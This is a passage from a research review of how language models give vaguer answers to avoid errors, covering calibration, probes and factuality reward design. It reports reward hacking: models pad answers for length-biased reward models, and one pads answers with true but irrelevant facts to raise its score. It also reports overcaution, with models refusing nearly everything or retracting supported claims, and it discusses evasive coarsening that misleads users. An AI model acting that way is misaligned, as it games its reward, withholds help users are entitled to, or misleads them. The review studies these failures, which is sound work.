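All of these results depend on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Goren and colleagues compared three types of score on biographies by gpt-oss-120b, using random pairs of one true and one false claim. The model's stated confidence was higher for the true claim in 74% of pairs, and a score calculated from the probabilities of the claim's words was higher in 69%. For the third score, they asked the model whether each claim was true and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. This score was higher for the true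 claim in only 35% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

Coarsening kept its advantage over deletion when the researchers switched from stated confidence to word probabilities. Its area was 26.8% smaller than deletion's, almost the same reduction as before, although both methods had higher risk overall. The researchers didn't test scores based on repeated sampling, such as Mohri and Hashimoto's.

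A score can also look better than it is if it mainly separates easy answers from hard ones. Suppose a model gives every claim about a famous person a 95 and every claim about an obscure person a 60. Across all biographies, true claims will usually have higher scores than false ones. Within one biography, however, all the scores are equal, so they don't help decide which claim to coarsen.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested how well confidence scores separate right from wrong in the answers of more than 50 models. The tasks, such as multiplying matrices, had long answers that a program can check piece by piece. The scores often failed for single pieces, such as one number in a matrix, but did better for whole lines. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking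 right answers above wrong ones. Multiplying matrices is very different from writing biographies, so these results don't measure how well coarsening works. However, two of the three researchers also developed selective abstraction, and the paper describes the problem as a general one.

Stated scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In Qwen3-4B's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, a threshold of 95 kept 74% of the information, and 46% of the claims were unsupported. Raising the threshold to 99 cut the information to 27.5% and the unsupported share to 18%. Coarsening can't correct errors that the model gives high scores. Even at 99, the biography still included the claim that the Oakland Raiders chose him 14th in the 2009 draft, when he was the seventh pick.

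### Putting the claims back together

Editing claims one at a time can leave some without the context they need, as when a filter removed a step from Rubin-Toles and colleagues' geometry solution. Goren and colleagues looked for this problem in ten biographies with 619 claims and found 114 links in which one claim relied on another to make sense. In 15 of these, at least one threshold coarsened or removed the claim that supplied the context but left the other unchanged. Only four of the 15 were unclear to a reader. The model scores all the claims together, using the full answer as input, which may explain why linked claims often become less specific together.

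The last step, writing a new text from the selected claims, also seems fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 500 of these texts with the roughly 24,000 claims selected for them and judged that 95.6% of the claims were fully preserved and 0.2% were distorted.

That check covered missing or altered claims but not added ones. The original biography of Heyward-Bey wrongly stated that he had won the Biletnikoff Award for the best college receiver. At a threshold of 99, the false claim was gone, but a claim explaining the award remained. The model still linked the award to him by writing that it "highlights the level of competition he faced".

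A text can also mislead when every selected claim is intact. Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research into the disease ALS, raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million in the 2010s. The $115 million figure is correct, but at a threshold of 90 only the $2.8 million remained, so the campaign appears to have raised a small fraction of what it did. Grice's maxim of quantity explains this, since a reader who sees one total assumes there isn't a much larger one.

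### The cost in time

On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took an average of 109 seconds to answer with low reasoning effort and 281 seconds with coarsening added. With high reasoning effort, it took 231 seconds, and risk barely fell, from 80.9% to 79.3%. Coarsening at a threshold of 80 reduced risk to 64.2% and kept 76% of the information.

For gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning was the better way to get a modest improvement, lowering risk from 91.8% to 80.1% without removing anything. Coarsening at a threshold of 20 reached almost the same risk, 80.0%, but kept only 63% of the information. Coarsening was useful for larger reductions, lowering risk to 63.9% at a threshold of 80. The reported times assume that the model works on all the ladders in parallel, so they understate the total computation.

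### From a target error rate to a threshold

An operator is more likely to have an error rate in mind than a threshold. Goren and colleagues convert an error rate into a threshold with the same ranking rule as Mohri and Hashimoto, but apply it to claims instead of whole answers. They label every rung of every ladder from the calibration prompts. Each original claim's score is the lowest threshold at which the selected version is supported, or 0 if the claim is supported as written.

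The target is much easier to meet than Mohri and Hashimoto's. A 10% limit on false claims allows five in an answer with fifty claims, whereas their limit applies to the share of answers that contain any false claim.

An omitted claim counts as correct, as an empty answer does in Mohri and Hashimoto's method. Suppose the system omits 40 of an answer's 100 claims, and 10 of the remaining 60 are false. The error rate is 10% by this count, but about 17% of the claims the reader sees are false.

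Goren and colleagues tested the rule 100 times for each model and set of prompts, using 30% of the prompts for calibration. Average risk was close to the target. When they set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to biographies, the results were less favorable but still broadly in line with the targets.

The averages don't show how far off a single calibration set can be. The proof assumes that claims are exchangeable, but they come in groups from the same answer. Thirty percent of the LongFact prompts is about 23 answers, with some 1,400 claims. If all the claims were independent, the true error rate would nearly always be within two percentage points of a 10% target. If the claims in each answer were all right or all wrong together, there would be only about 23 independent observations, and the rate could easily miss the target by ten points. The real uncertainty is somewhere between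 these two cases.

### Keep, coarsen once or omit

Huang and colleagues' method, compositional selective specificity, uses a much shorter ladder, with only three options for each claim: keep it, replace it with one coarser version, or omit it. The scores measure how well the available evidence supports a claim instead of how sure the model is. In the paper's example, the evidence confirms that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not the year given in the draft, so the system keeps the place and drops the year.

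Their measure of utility gives a supported claim 1 point if the system keeps it as written and 0.6 if it uses the coarser version. An omitted claim gets 0, and an unsupported claim gets −1 in either version. They divide the total by the number of claims in the original draft, so adding vague claims can't dilute the errors.

The selector has one threshold for original claims and another for coarser versions. It tries many pairs of thresholds on calibration data. For each pair, it counts the unsupported claims among those it would state and calculates a 95% upper bound on the true rate of unsupported claims. It rejects pairs whose bound is 10% or more and picks the remaining pair with the highest utility. With 100 stated claims, a pair passes if 4 are unsupported (a bound of 8.9%) and fails if 5 are (10.2%).

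The 10% limit probably had no effect in the main experiment. GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, and only 7.7% of its 11,705 claims were unsupported before any changes. Even with only 1,000 calibration claims, a selector that changed nothing would have met the limit. The thresholds therefore came from maximizing utility.

| Treatment of the 11,705 claims | Claims stated | Unsupported claims stated | Utility |
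|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 901 | 0.846 |
| Abstention on whole answers | 7,365 | 129 | 0.607 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 133 | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 72 | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 150 | 0.913 |
| Coarsening, perfect support labels | 11,056 | 0 | 0.936 |

### About 262 coarsened claims

The number of coarsened claims isn't in the paper's results table, but Huang and colleagues report the average specificity retained, which counts 1 for a claim in its original form and 0.6 for a coarser one. Each coarsened claim therefore lowers the total by 0.4, and

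coarsened claims = (claims stated − retention × all claims) ÷ 0.4

With calibrated thresholds, retention was 0.9381, which implies about 262 coarsened claims, allowing for rounding. That leaves 10,823 claims in their original wording, the same number that deletion keeps. The two methods therefore probably leave the same claims unchanged and differ only in how they treat the other 882. Deletion removes them all, while coarsening replaces 262 and omits 620.

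About 245 of the 262 coarser claims were supported and 17 were not. Together they add 245 × 0.6 − 17 = 130 points. Spread over 11,705 claims, that is the difference between 0.902 and 0.913. Deletion had already produced 83% of the total improvement over the unedited drafts. Some of the coarsening was also unnecessary, because 114 of the 882 claims had been supported as written.

Even so, the advantage over deletion doesn't depend on the choice of 0.6, because with these counts coarsening beats deletion whenever a supported coarse claim is worth more than 0.07 of a full one.

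Better support scores would have increased coarsening's advantage over deletion only slightly. Huang and colleagues also ran a selector that was given perfect information about which versions were supported, and it coarsened only about 252 of the 901 unsupported claims. The remaining 649 had no supported coarser version, so the selector omitted them. With the same information, deletion would score 0.923 and coarsening would add 0.013, compared with the 0.011 it added with real scores.

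The share of unsupported claims with a supported coarser version varied more in three smaller pilots. By the same calculation, it was 15%, 38% and 53%, but each pilot had only 38 to 55 unsupported claims.

### When fixed thresholds coarsen too much

Before calibration, Huang and colleagues' selector used fixed thresholds of 0.78 for original claims and 0.58 for coarser versions. Each pilot used 140 test prompts. Two of the pilots drew on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The numbers of coarsened claims come from the formula above.

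| Run | Claims | Coarsened, fixed | Coarsened, calibrated | Utility, fixed | Utility, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, all prompts | 11,705 | 2,108 (18%) | 262 (2%) | 0.852 | 0.913 |
| LongFact pilot | 757 | 686 (91%) | 29 (4%) | 0.584 | 0.929 |
| HotpotQA pilot, GPT-5.4 | 470 | 293 (62%) | 15 (3%) | 0.596 | 0.862 |
| HotpotQA pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 648 | 390 (60%) | 35 (5%) | 0.708 | 0.930 |

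On the full set of LongFact prompts, fixed thresholds did only slightly better than no editing and clearly worse than deletion. The drafts contained only 901 unsupported claims, so at least 1,200 of the 2,108 coarsened claims must have been supported as written. Each unnecessary replacement reduced utility by at least 0.4 points.

The thresholds were reasonable. Keeping a claim with probability p of being supported earns 2p − 1 points on average. A coarser version that is certain to be supported earns 0.6, so keeping the original is better when p is above 0.8, close to the threshold of 0.78. But the scores were not true probabilities, and many supported claims scored too low.

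The same thresholds coarsened 18% of the claims in one LongFact run and 91% in the other. Huang and colleagues fitted the scoring model separately for each run, using only 30 prompts in the pilots, so a score of 0.78 could mean something quite different each time. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem, because on the full set 99.3% of the claims stated with fixed thresholds were supported, compared with 98.7% after calibration.

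When most claims are true, even an editor that changes false claims more often than true ones will make many unnecessary changes. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that revise text without a ladder or threshold. Of 482 claims in 77 paragraphs, 52% were supported and 5% were overstated or contradicted. GPT models were two to two and a half times as likely to soften an overstated claim as a supported one. But supported claims were about ten times as common, so the models softened four or five of them for every overstated one. About a third of the claims that GPT-6 Astra retracted under the default prompt were supported.

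### Why the gains differ so much

Much of the difference between the two papers comes from the error rates of the drafts. Most of the biographical claims by the gpt-oss models were unsupported, which left many to repair. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, more than 92% of claims needed no change, so coarsening could affect the average only through the remaining fewer than 8%.

The number of less specific versions written for each claim probably matters too. Goren and colleagues' models wrote more than four per claim on average, while Huang and colleagues' system had one. If that version was still too specific, the system could only omit the claim. Some of the 649 claims without a supported coarser version might have had one if the system had written more versions. But even if all 901 unsupported claims had a supported coarser version, utility with perfect labels would rise only from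 0.936 to 0.969, because each would earn just 0.6 points.

Differences in scoring make the gap look even larger. Goren and colleagues report a percentage reduction in area, summed over every threshold, including very strict ones that few operators would choose. Huang and colleagues report an average over all claims at one setting. In their results, deletion falls 0.098 short of a perfect utility of 1 and coarsening falls 0.087 short, which is an 11% reduction in the shortfall. That looks much closer to Goren and colleagues' average of 13% on LongFact, although the two percentages measure different things.

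The closest match between the studies is GPT-5.2 on LongFact, a fairly accurate model answering the same kind of question as GPT-5.4. Its area fell by 10.65%, but this was only 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, from 14.0 to 12.5. Huang and colleagues' utility rose by 1.1 points when converted to a 100-point scale. The units differ, but both results suggest that coarsening has a small overall advantage over deletion when a model makes few errors.

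As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated either comparison with newer models. Ellinger and Groh cite both papers but test only questions about single facts. *Think Through Uncertainty* uses its trained confidence scores to select claims, not to coarsen them. A natural next experiment would combine scores like these with a full ladder.

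## Whether models coarsen unprompted, and what training rewards

The systems described so far coarsen answers with extra sampling, prompts or training. A model that coarsened on its own would have to detect that it lacks a detail and use less specific wording as a result. Srinivas and colleagues looked for both abilities in the Pythia models and concluded, more strongly than their experiments support, that the models have the necessary information but don't use it.

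### Real and invented names in Pythia

The researchers took about 4,500 facts of eight types from Wikidata, such as where a person was born or which company owns a product. For each fact, a language model wrote unfinished sentences with varying amounts of context, the shortest being like "Allan Peiper was born in". It also invented similar-sounding names to replace the real ones. The researchers then searched Pythia's public training data for a sample of the names. Depending on the type of fact, real names appeared a median of 112 to 1,989 times and invented names 0 to 2 times.

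They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. One probe used the activations at the end of a name to predict whether the name was real. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real name above a random invented one, was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe used the activations just before the completion to predict whether the model was about to write something specific, like "Victoria", or something generic, like "a region in Australia". It did no better than chance with activations from early layers but did well with those from later layers.

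The result for names is solid, but a model can recognize a name without having learned the person's birthplace. Peiper's name could appear in hundreds of race reports that never mention where he was born, and coarsening depends on detecting that the birthplace is missing. The result for completions is almost inevitable, because a model computes its next word from the same activations the probe reads, and "Victoria" and "a region" begin with different words. The probe did worse when the researchers drew completions at random because the random draw happens after the activations are fixed.

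The researchers graded free completions from two Pythia models, which mostly wrote specific completions for both real and invented names. They also measured how likely models of all sizes rated a set of ready-made completions. Smaller models rated generic completions as more likely, while larger models favored specific ones, especially with longer context.

It is hard to call this a fault. Some of the generic options were vacuous, such as "his hometown" and "his birthplace", and a cooperative speaker wouldn't say that Peiper was born in his birthplace either. Invented people also have no true birthplace to describe less specifically. The context could have supported a coarse answer, but the researchers had removed clues such as the word "Australian" to avoid giving the answer away. The model therefore often had to choose between a made-up fact and an empty phrase.

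The third reason is that Pythia models have had no instruction training and only predict how a text continues. Whoever writes "Allan Peiper was born in" usually knows the place and is about to name it, so even a perfect predictor with no information about Peiper would spread its probability over many place names. Srinivas and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models prefer specific completions because online text is usually specific. The preference is weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question.

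### Default answers from instruction-trained models

Chatbots get further training on instructions and human preferences, which could in principle teach them to coarsen. In the workshop talk *Beyond Factuality*, Yona (2025) argued that developers don't train models to do this and that models are bad at it. Yona conjectured that models give full birth dates they are unsure of because they have learned to favor that format over accuracy. But the talk's evidence on granularity still came from the 2024 study of PaLM 2. Yona also said that leading models almost never decline a question on SimpleQA Verified, although Claude Opus 4 declined most of its questions in the benchmark's own paper.

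On his project page, *Granularity & Uncertainty in LLM Responses*, Lukas Ellinger asks whether a model that is uncertain of an exact birthday will give only the year. The page has no results, but the figures he and Groh published in November 2026 can be used to work out an answer for four instruction-trained models. Ellinger and Groh scored each model's ordinary answers twice, once subtracting a point for every error and once with no penalty.

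1. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.
2. Whatever remains after the right and wrong answers is the share of questions that the model didn't answer.
3. The score without the penalty, divided by accuracy, is the average credit for a correct answer. A full date or a city earns 1, and coarser answers earn less.

| Model | Dates unanswered | Dates wrong | Credit per correct date | Credit per correct place |
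|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.6% | 86% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.3% | 61% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 39% | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 48% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

When these models were right, they had nearly always given the full date or the city. Some of the missing credit for dates comes from ancient figures for whom only a year or a century is on record. The models almost never declined to answer, even though they got 39% to 86% of the dates wrong. Many of the wrong dates were partly right, since cutting Ministral's dates to the year nearly doubled its accuracy. Gemma answered that the film director David Lean died on April 20, 1991, but he died on April 16. In 20 further samples, the day varied but the month and year were always April 1991, so Gemma could have left out the day.

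Telling the models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details made little difference for most of them. In Ellinger and Groh's test, accuracy on dates rose by about 7 points for Gemma and by less than 1.5 points for the other three.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it shows that these four models don't coarsen by default. The questions were short and about famous people, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. The largest commercial models don't seem to have been measured in a comparable way, though *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* found that GPT models soften claims when they revise text.

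Granuscore, the automatic measure of coarseness, gives weaker evidence. Ellinger and colleagues applied it to six sets of answers from open models to 16,689 questions. Wrong answers averaged 66.0 and correct ones 69.6, where a higher score means coarser. This gap mostly reflects that specific questions are harder, so it is weak evidence that models go wrong by being too specific. The reference answers averaged 45.8 for questions the models got wrong and 59.4 for those they got right. Wrong answers were therefore about 20 points coarser than their references, and correct ones about 10.

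### Ratings that favor length, and rewards that favor refusal

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. How much detail the model learns to include therefore depends on which answers the scoring system rewards.

Many developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these reward models learn that people tend to rate longer responses higher. The model in training then writes longer and longer answers, padding them with repetition and empty phrases. Longer answers aren't necessarily more specific, since padding can be vague. But raters who can't check a date have little reason to prefer an answer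 that gives only the year, and Yaniv and Foster's respondents preferred a precise estimate even when they knew it was wrong.

Rewards for short factual answers usually give credit only for the reference answer, as most benchmarks do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.1 for declining and 0 for anything else in a valid format. If the reference is a full date, a model that gives only the correct year scores lower than one that says "I don't know". This reward trains a model to either give the full answer or decline.

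In the version that judged only final answers, their Qwen3-4B model went from attempting 73% of SimpleQA questions to about 6%. Its error rate fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and its accuracy from 2.7% to 0.7%. Whether the model declined also depended on the prompt. When the researchers included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and tested the model without it, the model didn't decline a single unanswerable question.

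### Fewer claims after training for accuracy

For long answers, Wang and colleagues used a different reward:

reward = (1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × low-detail penalty

The low-detail penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some additional information and 1 for a bare answer. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported. A rich answer with 17 claims is then fully supported 17% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.17. A bare answer with 5 claims is fully supported 59% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.39 after the penalty. The penalty is therefore far too small to favor the rich answer, since the bare one still earns more than twice the reward.

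The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts. The number of true claims per answer is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were true.

| Prompts and training | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, judging the answer only | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, also judging a summary of the reasoning | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
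| LongFact, before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, judging the answer only | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact, also judging a summary of the reasoning | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the better version of the training produced more true claims in half the space. On LongFact, where nine in ten claims were already true, it removed two false claims per answer but also about six true ones.

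The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%. But an answer with no claims counts as correct, and the trained models refused about 30% of these prompts. If every refusal counted as correct, about 14 of every 70 biographies the models wrote, or 20%, were fully correct.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to restore the lost detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded the more informative one. This didn't increase the number of claims. They suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones, although it was supposed to ignore accuracy. In the other, the reward depended on the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer. Answers got longer, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those tested.

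### True statements about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with separate terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims, F is the number supported by a web search, and λ and μ set the weights. A badly formatted answer gets −1. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

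| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

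Rewarding accuracy alone didn't make these answers less detailed, partly because of the "+ 1" in the formula. With no false claims, an answer with one true claim earns only 0.5, while an answer with nine earns 0.9, so the accuracy term already discourages very short answers.

The model also scored well by adding true statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. This differs from coarsening because general facts about immigration law don't follow from a claim about Wildes. For the reader, though, the result is similar to a vacuous claim. The relevance term largely fixed the problem, but giving detail more weight brought it back.

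The difference between the second and third rows of the table is puzzling. With λ at 0.01, the detail term contributed less than 0.04 in total, so some of the 8 extra claims may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. With about a tenth of the original training, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Longer training might have produced better results. When they trained all five methods on the same model, none produced a substantial improvement.

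They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by models trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. But the other methods that produced long answers had rates of up to about 46%, so the reward is probably not the main cause. The true rates are probably lower, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels.

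Two other methods show more extreme results. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, so a model scores higher on average by declining whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. Several of Amatya and colleagues' training runs with this reward produced a model that refused nearly everything. The FAITH model, trained on short reference answers, wrote biographies with an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Its share of supported claims was still the highest of all, at 37.4%.

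### What claim counts miss

These studies measure detail by counting claims, so they can detect omission but not coarsening. "Earhart was born on 24 July 1897" and "Earhart was born in 1897" each count as one claim. A model could replace every date with a decade without changing its measured detail.

The accuracy reward encourages coarsening, because a vaguer claim is more likely to be supported. Only the relevance judge might penalize a claim like "Earhart was born". None of these studies reports how specific the remaining claims were, so it is unknown whether trained models have started to coarsen in this way. Scoring old and new answers with the entity-count measure would be a simple way to find out.

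Other researchers try to balance the pressures. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference model's score and a length penalty to its factuality reward. *InFact* (2025) uses training examples that replace a correct but coarse answer with a finer one, and a wrong answer with an abstention. This raised informativeness on GRANOLA questions, but it teaches a model to add detail whether or not the model had already learned it.

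To encourage coarsening, a reward must give partial credit for correct coarse answers and penalize errors. Without the penalty, naming a city every time is already a good strategy. Ellinger and Groh scored models' answers about places with and without a penalty for errors. Without one, the default answers of all four models scored higher than those of the versions trained to coarsen. With a 1-point penalty, the trained versions scored higher for three of the four models.

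### Honest coarsening and evasion

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behavior. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with avoiding factual errors and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels of authority in the February 2025 version, where "Express uncertainty" is a guideline and ranks below the user-level rules against lying and factual errors.

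Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe as crucial to training and as directly shaping Claude's behavior. Anthropic also says it wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty.

Coarsening helps a model avoid factual errors, but it expresses uncertainty only when the listener can infer doubt from it, as in Grice's example of the friend in the South of France. Whether that inference is correct also determines whether the coarsening is honest or evasive. If a model has a reliable full date but gives only the year to a user who asked for the date, the answer is true but misleading, because the user will conclude that the model doesn't know the full date. The model could withhold the date honestly by saying that it is doing so. If the model is unsure of the day, the year is the most it can properly claim,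 and the user's conclusion is correct.

Repeated sampling gives a rough test of which case applies. If 20 samples agree on the year but not the day, as Gemma's did for some dates, answering with the year reflects what the model can reliably produce. If all 20 agree on the day and the model still gives only the year, it is leaving out a detail it can produce consistently, although there may be other good reasons to omit the day from a short answer.

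The test can assess whether an answer is honest but not whether it is true. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898, so "born in 1898" is an honest answer from that model, even though he was born in 1893.
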